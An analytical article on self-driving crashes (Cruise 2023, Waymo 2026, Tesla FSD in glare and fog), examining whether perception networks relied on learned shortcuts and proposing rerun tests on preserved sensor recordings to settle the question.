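On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, and the impact sent her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

Cruise hired a law firm to investigate, and the firm published its report together with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined the two into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Parts of the technical analysis are redacted, including the direction the woman was moving when the first car hit her. Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible.

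| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The taxi predicts that the woman will cross its lane, and keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | Its predicted paths for her and the other car are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The other car hits her |
| −2.0 | The taxi stops tracking her, then detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters its lane about 21 feet ahead |
| −0.3 | It classifies her correctly for the last time |
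| −0.25 | It sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact |
| +1.78 | It stops |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| +8.8 | It stops for good |

This record does mention a learned component, a machine-learning model that predicted the woman would have left the taxi's lane by the time it arrived. The taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in that lane. She left it in time, but the software did not account for the possibility that the other car might hit her, although it had predicted paths for both. The public record does not show whether the model had learned from data in which cars almost never hit pedestrians, or whether engineers had left such collisions out of the design.

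According to Exponent, the taxi would have avoided the impact if it had braked as soon as the woman entered the lane. It braked later, in response to an unidentified object in the space ahead, which its designers had programmed it to treat as a possible person. A system that brakes for anything solid depends less on identifying objects correctly, so this rule also offers some protection against learned shortcuts.

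At the moment of impact, the taxi's own body hid much of the woman from its lidar. This contributed to a wrong estimate of her position, and the software classified the collision as a side impact when she was under the taxi's front wheel.

Her feet and lower legs were visible throughout to the wide-angle camera on the taxi's left side. The system briefly detected the legs after the collision but never classified or tracked them.

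The failure to classify the legs is the part of these crash records that most resembles the failures researchers have studied in pedestrian detectors. Presumably, few training images showed a person lying under a car with only the lower legs in view. A network that had learned to associate legs with an upright body above them might well not recognize these legs as part of a person. In the experiment by Henriksson and colleagues, a small detector missed more people when their upper half was covered than when their lower half was.

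Other explanations are possible. A wide-angle lens distorts objects close to the car, and the visible part of the legs may have been too small to identify. Tracking software may also ignore an object until detecting it several times in a row. Koopman does not say which of these applied, and he describes no test of the network on similar images.

The taxi pulled over partly because of an explicit design assumption. Cruise had built its cars to move out of traffic after some collisions, to reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. An error in the taxi's map also contributed to the decision. The taxi started moving again one-twentieth of a second after it stopped, before its remote staff had connected, and Koopman argues that it should have waited for them. A compulsory wait could have prevented the dragging even if the network had still failed to recognise the legs.

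### Santa Monica, 2026: a child behind a parked car

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV during morning drop-off and had minor injuries, according to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

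Only Waymo has published an account of what the system detected and when. In a statement quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*, the company says its system detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge from behind the SUV. The taxi then braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If this account is accurate, a learned correlation is not needed to explain the crash, because the child was hidden until it was too late to avoid contact.

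Waymo also says that, according to a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026). If the taxi and the human driver both approached at 17 mph and braked at 0.8 g, a typical figure for hard braking on a dry road, the impact speeds imply that the human would have started braking about a quarter of a second later than the taxi. The difference is plausible, but the comparison takes the approach speed as given.

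The approach speed made a large difference here. Braking at a constant rate over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253, which is about the square of 15.9. A car that approached at 15 mph and braked equally hard from the same point would therefore have stopped just short of the child.

NHTSA is asking whether the taxi drove cautiously enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. A crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were also in the area. Together, these conditions made a child behind the SUV much more likely than on an ordinary street, though none of them showed that one was there.

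It is appropriate for a car to rely on context when deciding to slow down, because it loses only a few seconds if no child appears. A detector that used the same context to report a child who might not be there would produce many false alarms. The agency is examining how Waymo designed its system to behave around schools, which involves written rules as well as anything the system learned.

The investigation still appears to be open. NHTSA started it on 28 January 2026 as a preliminary evaluation, which is the early stage of a defect inquiry, and it covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The agency's more recent action on Waymo concerns a different problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles on 9 November.

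### Tesla: cameras that cannot see and a system that does not notice

Sun glare, fog and dust can hide an object directly in front of a car. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating crashes in such conditions involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to stay attentive. One of the crashes had killed a pedestrian. In its opening document, NHTSA said it would assess how well FSD detected and responded to reduced visibility, and whether there had been other similar crashes.

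NHTSA moved the case to an *engineering analysis* in March 2026, a later stage that often precedes a recall. The analysis focuses on Tesla's degradation detection system, which is supposed to recognise when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver in time (NHTSA, 2026).

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's findings so far that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla updated how the system detects camera degradation after the pedestrian's death, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes under review. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA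 heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, adds that the agency was looking at six more possibly related crashes.

These crashes involve two separate failures: missing the vehicle or person, and failing to detect that the cameras could not see.

The most obvious explanation for missed objects in glare or fog is that the car's sensors could not detect them, but this depends on which sensors the car has. Tesla stopped using radar with FSD in 2021, and radar works much better than cameras in poor visibility. Radar or another sensor that Tesla could have fitted may therefore have detected an object that the car's own sensors could not.

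A learned correlation could also have contributed. A washed-out image contains less evidence of the car ahead, so the network may rely more on what roads usually look like, and most stretches of road are empty. But even a network that ignored context entirely would miss the car if the image contained no evidence of it.

The failure to warn the driver is harder to classify because the published findings do not show what kind of degradation detector Tesla uses. It may be a network trained on too few kinds of glare, or it may compare some measure of image quality with a threshold that engineers chose.

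NHTSA is still collecting evidence. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, asks Tesla for more information about FSD's possible failure to detect poor visibility and alert the driver. According to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), in which the Chinese technology site 快科技 repeats a report by the American site Electrek, the letter contained 24 requests with a deadline of 12 August. One was for material related to an internal Tesla document whose title translates as "Radar Saves Us". If that document contains tests of the same scenes with and without radar, it could help show how many of the missed objects were invisible only to the cameras. There has been no report of a recall or of the case closing.

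### Why the records rarely identify a learned correlation

Crash records mainly show whether harm followed a failure, which is the last of the four questions to ask about one. To find out whether a correlation was in the data, investigators would need the training images or at least counts of what they contain. Companies do not normally publish these, and the published accounts of the four cases do not include them.

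To find out whether the network used the correlation, investigators would need to change the suspected cue and run the network again. In Tempe, Volvo's simulations varied how the woman walked but not what she looked like, and they modelled Volvo's system instead of Uber's. The log of Uber's system records its labels and predicted paths, including a switch from "vehicle" to "bicycle", but not which features led to each label.

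Learned correlations are also easy to overlook because nothing has broken. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise taxi. The same inspection would find no fault in a network that relies on a shortcut, since the network is doing what its training rewarded. Koopman uses the term *functional insufficiencies* for cases where a system works as built but is not good enough for the situation.

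Investigators may not need to identify the cause to recommend a remedy. In the Tempe case, the NTSB said Uber should have expected that its software could fail to classify the woman, and concentrated on the missing safeguards. A second operator or working emergency brakes could have saved her whether the software had learned a bad rule or an engineer had written one. This approach is sensible for preventing deaths, but it doesn't explain where the wrong labels came from.

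Much of the evidence also comes from companies with an interest in the outcome. Cruise paid for the analysis of its own crash, and Waymo supplied the account of the braking and the comparison with a human driver. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all the relevant crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

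Tesla has also redacted some of its crash reports, and an outsider cannot tell from these whether perception failed at all. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes where the cars stopped dead* that Tesla blacked out the reasons in its reports on two fatal crashes in which its cars had been standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Lambert (2026) describes another death in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median and killed a man*. Tesla confirmed that the system was on in that crash but redacted its report.

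Even a complete record of a single crash is weak evidence of a systematic error, because a network that misses one person in a hundred at random will sometimes miss someone in an unusual place. Investigators also see mainly the cases that end in a collision. If the same system had recognised 50 other people pushing bicycles across roads at night, a link between bicycles and the wrong label would look much less likely.

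### A test that could settle the question

Uber could have used video from its cars, without altering any images, to check whether its system classified people differently when they had bicycles or were away from crosswalks. The cars recorded continuously, and their operators had occasionally encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. If enough recordings survived, the company could have compared people in each situation at similar distances and in similar light.

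A more direct test would rerun the same version of the software on the original sensor recordings. Investigators would first check that it made the same errors, then change one thing at a time. For Tempe, they could remove the bicycle or add a crosswalk under the woman's feet. For San Francisco, they could show the same length of leg beside a parked car instead of a wheel, or restore the rest of the body. For the Tesla crashes, they could remove only the glare, or leave it and show the vehicle that was ahead on a less typical stretch of road.

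| Cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Learned correlation | The label changes when the suspected cue changes and the visible part of the person stays the same |
| Written assumption | The car's response changes when engineers change the rule, even if the labels stay the same |
| Physical invisibility | Changing the surroundings does not help, and people cannot find the person in the recordings either |

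The edits would need controls, such as the second network that Pérez-García and colleagues used to check their altered X-rays. Investigators should also make edits of similar size that ought not to matter, such as removing a bush instead of the bicycle. They would have to edit the lidar and radar recordings to match the camera images, or the sensor data would be inconsistent. They would also need to repeat the test on many similar scenes, since a single crash is only one case.

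If the label did depend on the bicycle, investigators would finally look for the cause in the training data. They would count the people pushing bicycles, then have the company retrain the network with more of them and, for comparison, retrain another copy with the same number of extra ordinary pedestrians. If the first network performed better than the second, that would be good evidence that the original network had learned the wrong rule from its data.

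An independent laboratory could run the tests under a confidentiality agreement and release only the results, so a company would not have to publish its software. NHTSA already demands internal documents, and according to 快科技 Tesla could face fines of up to $27,874 a day for failing to respond to the July letter. It is less clear whether the agency could also compel a company to rerun its network on altered recordings.

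A rerun is possible only if the company has kept the raw recordings and the exact version of the software that was driving. Koopman found no mention in the Cruise reports of a methodical plan to preserve this evidence, beyond downloading data from the car. Companies update their driving software often, so unless a rule requires them to keep the old version after a serious crash, the network that made the mistake may no longer exist when someone investigates it.
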